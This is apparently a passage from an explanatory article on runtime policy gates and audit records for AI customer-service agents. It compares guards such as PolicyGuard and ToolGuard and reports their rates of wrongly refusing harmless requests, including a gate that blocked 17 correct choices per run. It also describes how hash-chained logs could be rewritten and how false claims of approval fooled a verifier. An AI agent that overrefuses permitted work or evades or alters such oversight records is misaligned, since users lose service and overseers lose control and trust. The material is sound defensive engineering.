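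The arithmetic is exact, but 0.8 is only the model's estimate. To find out whether the model is right about 80% of such complaints, someone has to check it on complaints with known answers.

Chatterji and colleagues tested four methods on 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, with another model labelling the replies:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
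| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers but refused 23 more harmless requests. A stricter judge might produce similar results, so the difference may not be due to the logic. The clearer benefit is that a reviewer can see which condition led to a refusal. Increasing the number of conditions from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but increasing it to 24 changed nothing.

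Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks also combine a model with exact logic. A model turns a company document into logical rules, which people can edit. When a chatbot answers a question, the service translates the conversation into variables such as `days_since_delivery = 12`. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them. If the translation turns "it came the week before last" into 5 days, the solver will apply the rules correctly but to the wrong delivery date. The service can report a translation as ambiguous when several attempts disagree, but it can't detect a misreading that they all share.

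Small errors of interpretation can add up over a long job. Zhang and colleagues' gate uses a model to match each request to a step in the project. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was still right about 97.6% of the time, but the share of projects completed without a mistake fell from 100% to 78%. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognizes when a task is due, a gate that enforced a model's judgment lowered a small agent's score from 0.63 to 0.55. It refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

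When the model is unsure whether a complaint describes damage, the shop should ask for a photo or pass the case to a person. The shop can refuse automatically when the delivery was too long ago.

### A verifier that reads the whole conversation

Kang and colleagues argue that many policy checks need a model because the relevant facts are in the conversation. Their verifier, PolicyGuard, reads the conversation, the written policy and a generated checklist before each call that would change something. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it gives the agent a specific next step, such as offering insurance and recording the answer.

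They compared it with ToolGuard's Python guards on 50 airline tasks. The figures are the shares of tasks completed in all four attempts:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.460 | 0.520 | 0.580 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.720 | 0.580 | 0.780 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.600 |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents completed every task that called for a refusal, and none did worse on tasks that called for a change. PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58% of attempted changes, while ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79%.

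Reading the conversation made a large difference. In an experiment with a simpler version of PolicyGuard, agents succeeded in 26% of runs that called for a change. When the researchers removed the conversation, the agents succeeded in none of 104 such runs.

The overall evidence is weaker than the airline table suggests. Some of the gains for individual agents could be due to chance, although the combined result is statistically significant. PolicyGuard added only one completed task out of 114 in retail and one out of 114 in telecom.

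False claims can also cause PolicyGuard to make mistakes. When customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks completed in all four attempts fell from 24 to 21. The refund desk can therefore use code to check the amount, date and approval, and a model to check whether the customer agreed to store credit instead of cash. Having the customer press a button to agree would be better still, because code could then check the agreement too.

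### What the record should hold

After the manager approves the $64 refund, the gate could write this record:

```text
time        7 October 2026, 14:32:08 UTC
call        issue_refund(order W2890, amount 64)
rule        large_refund, version 7
source      "Refunds above $50 need a manager's approval."
facts       delivered 12 days ago; earlier refunds $0
approval    A-318, manager 4, $64 on W2890, use 1 of 1
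decision    allow
outcome     paid
previous    9f3c...
```

A full record would list every rule that applied. The gate should store the facts as they were at the time of the decision, because someone may later correct the delivery date. It should record the decision and the outcome separately, because an approved payment can still fail.

In *From Prompts to Contracts*, Ahn and Kim (2026) describe a system that answers questions about Korean companies and records whether each source was live, a local copy or a fallback. The shop could likewise record whether a delivery date came from the current database or from last night's copy. If a model evaluated a condition, Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing its prompt and output as well.

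The last line of the record holds a hash, a short code calculated from the previous record's text that changes if anyone edits that text. If someone changes $64 to $46, the hash in the next record no longer matches. A person who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the shop should regularly send the latest hash to a place that person can't edit.

Existing agent logs often lack the most important fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed such logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. An auditor couldn't tell from such a log whether a manager approved a refund before or after the agent paid it.

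Shah and Kathrotia also compared kinds of log on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as an approval reused after a rollback. A log of only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while their full record revealed 98.3%, and neither produced a false alarm. They designed both the faults and the record, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere. Recording an action added little overhead, typically 22 microseconds and about 700 bytes.

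The shop can test whether its record is complete by rerunning the rules on it. Sankar and colleagues did this with LEANGUARD's records and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions. If a rerun gives a different decision, the record may be missing a fact that the gate used.

### When the tools or the policy change

A gate can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the payment team renames the argument `amount` to `refund_amount`. The gate can't find the value it needs, so it fails closed and someone notices quickly. Now suppose the team keeps the name but changes the unit from cents to dollars. The rule still requires a manager's approval only above 5000, which used to mean $50, so a $4,000 refund now passes without approval because its value is 4000.

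Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing hashes of the rule files and tool schemas with the record. The shop can also block a tool whenever its schema differs from the one it last tested. This catches the new name, but it catches the new unit only if the team updated the schema, so the shop should also send a $50.01 refund through a test copy of the payment system after every change.

New tools need a rule before the agent can use them. In LEANGUARD's finance test, nobody had described the effects of a tool for trading options, so the gate blocked all 212 calls to it. Blocking them is inconvenient, but safer than letting the agent trade while someone writes the description.

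Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. After reviewing and testing the new rule, the developer can replay last month's calls with both versions and show the manager every decision that differs. The manager may notice customers who bought something when the shop still promised 30 days. The code can't determine what the shop owes them, so she has to decide and add the answer to the policy. She also has to decide whether approvals given under the old policy remain valid.

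When a rule and a test conflict, sometimes the test is wrong. In an older version of τ²-bench, the reference solution cancelled a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation under the policy, and Zhang and colleagues' gate refused the cancellation. In the newer version, the reference solution first upgrades the booking to business class, which makes the cancellation valid.

The shop may also replace the model behind its assistant, and rules in code can stay the same when it does. In Ahn and Kim's tests, the checks enforced by code passed in all 270 runs with three different models. But if a model answers "Did this arrive broken?", a new version may judge a scratched lid differently, so the shop should test the new version on old complaints before using it to decide any refunds.
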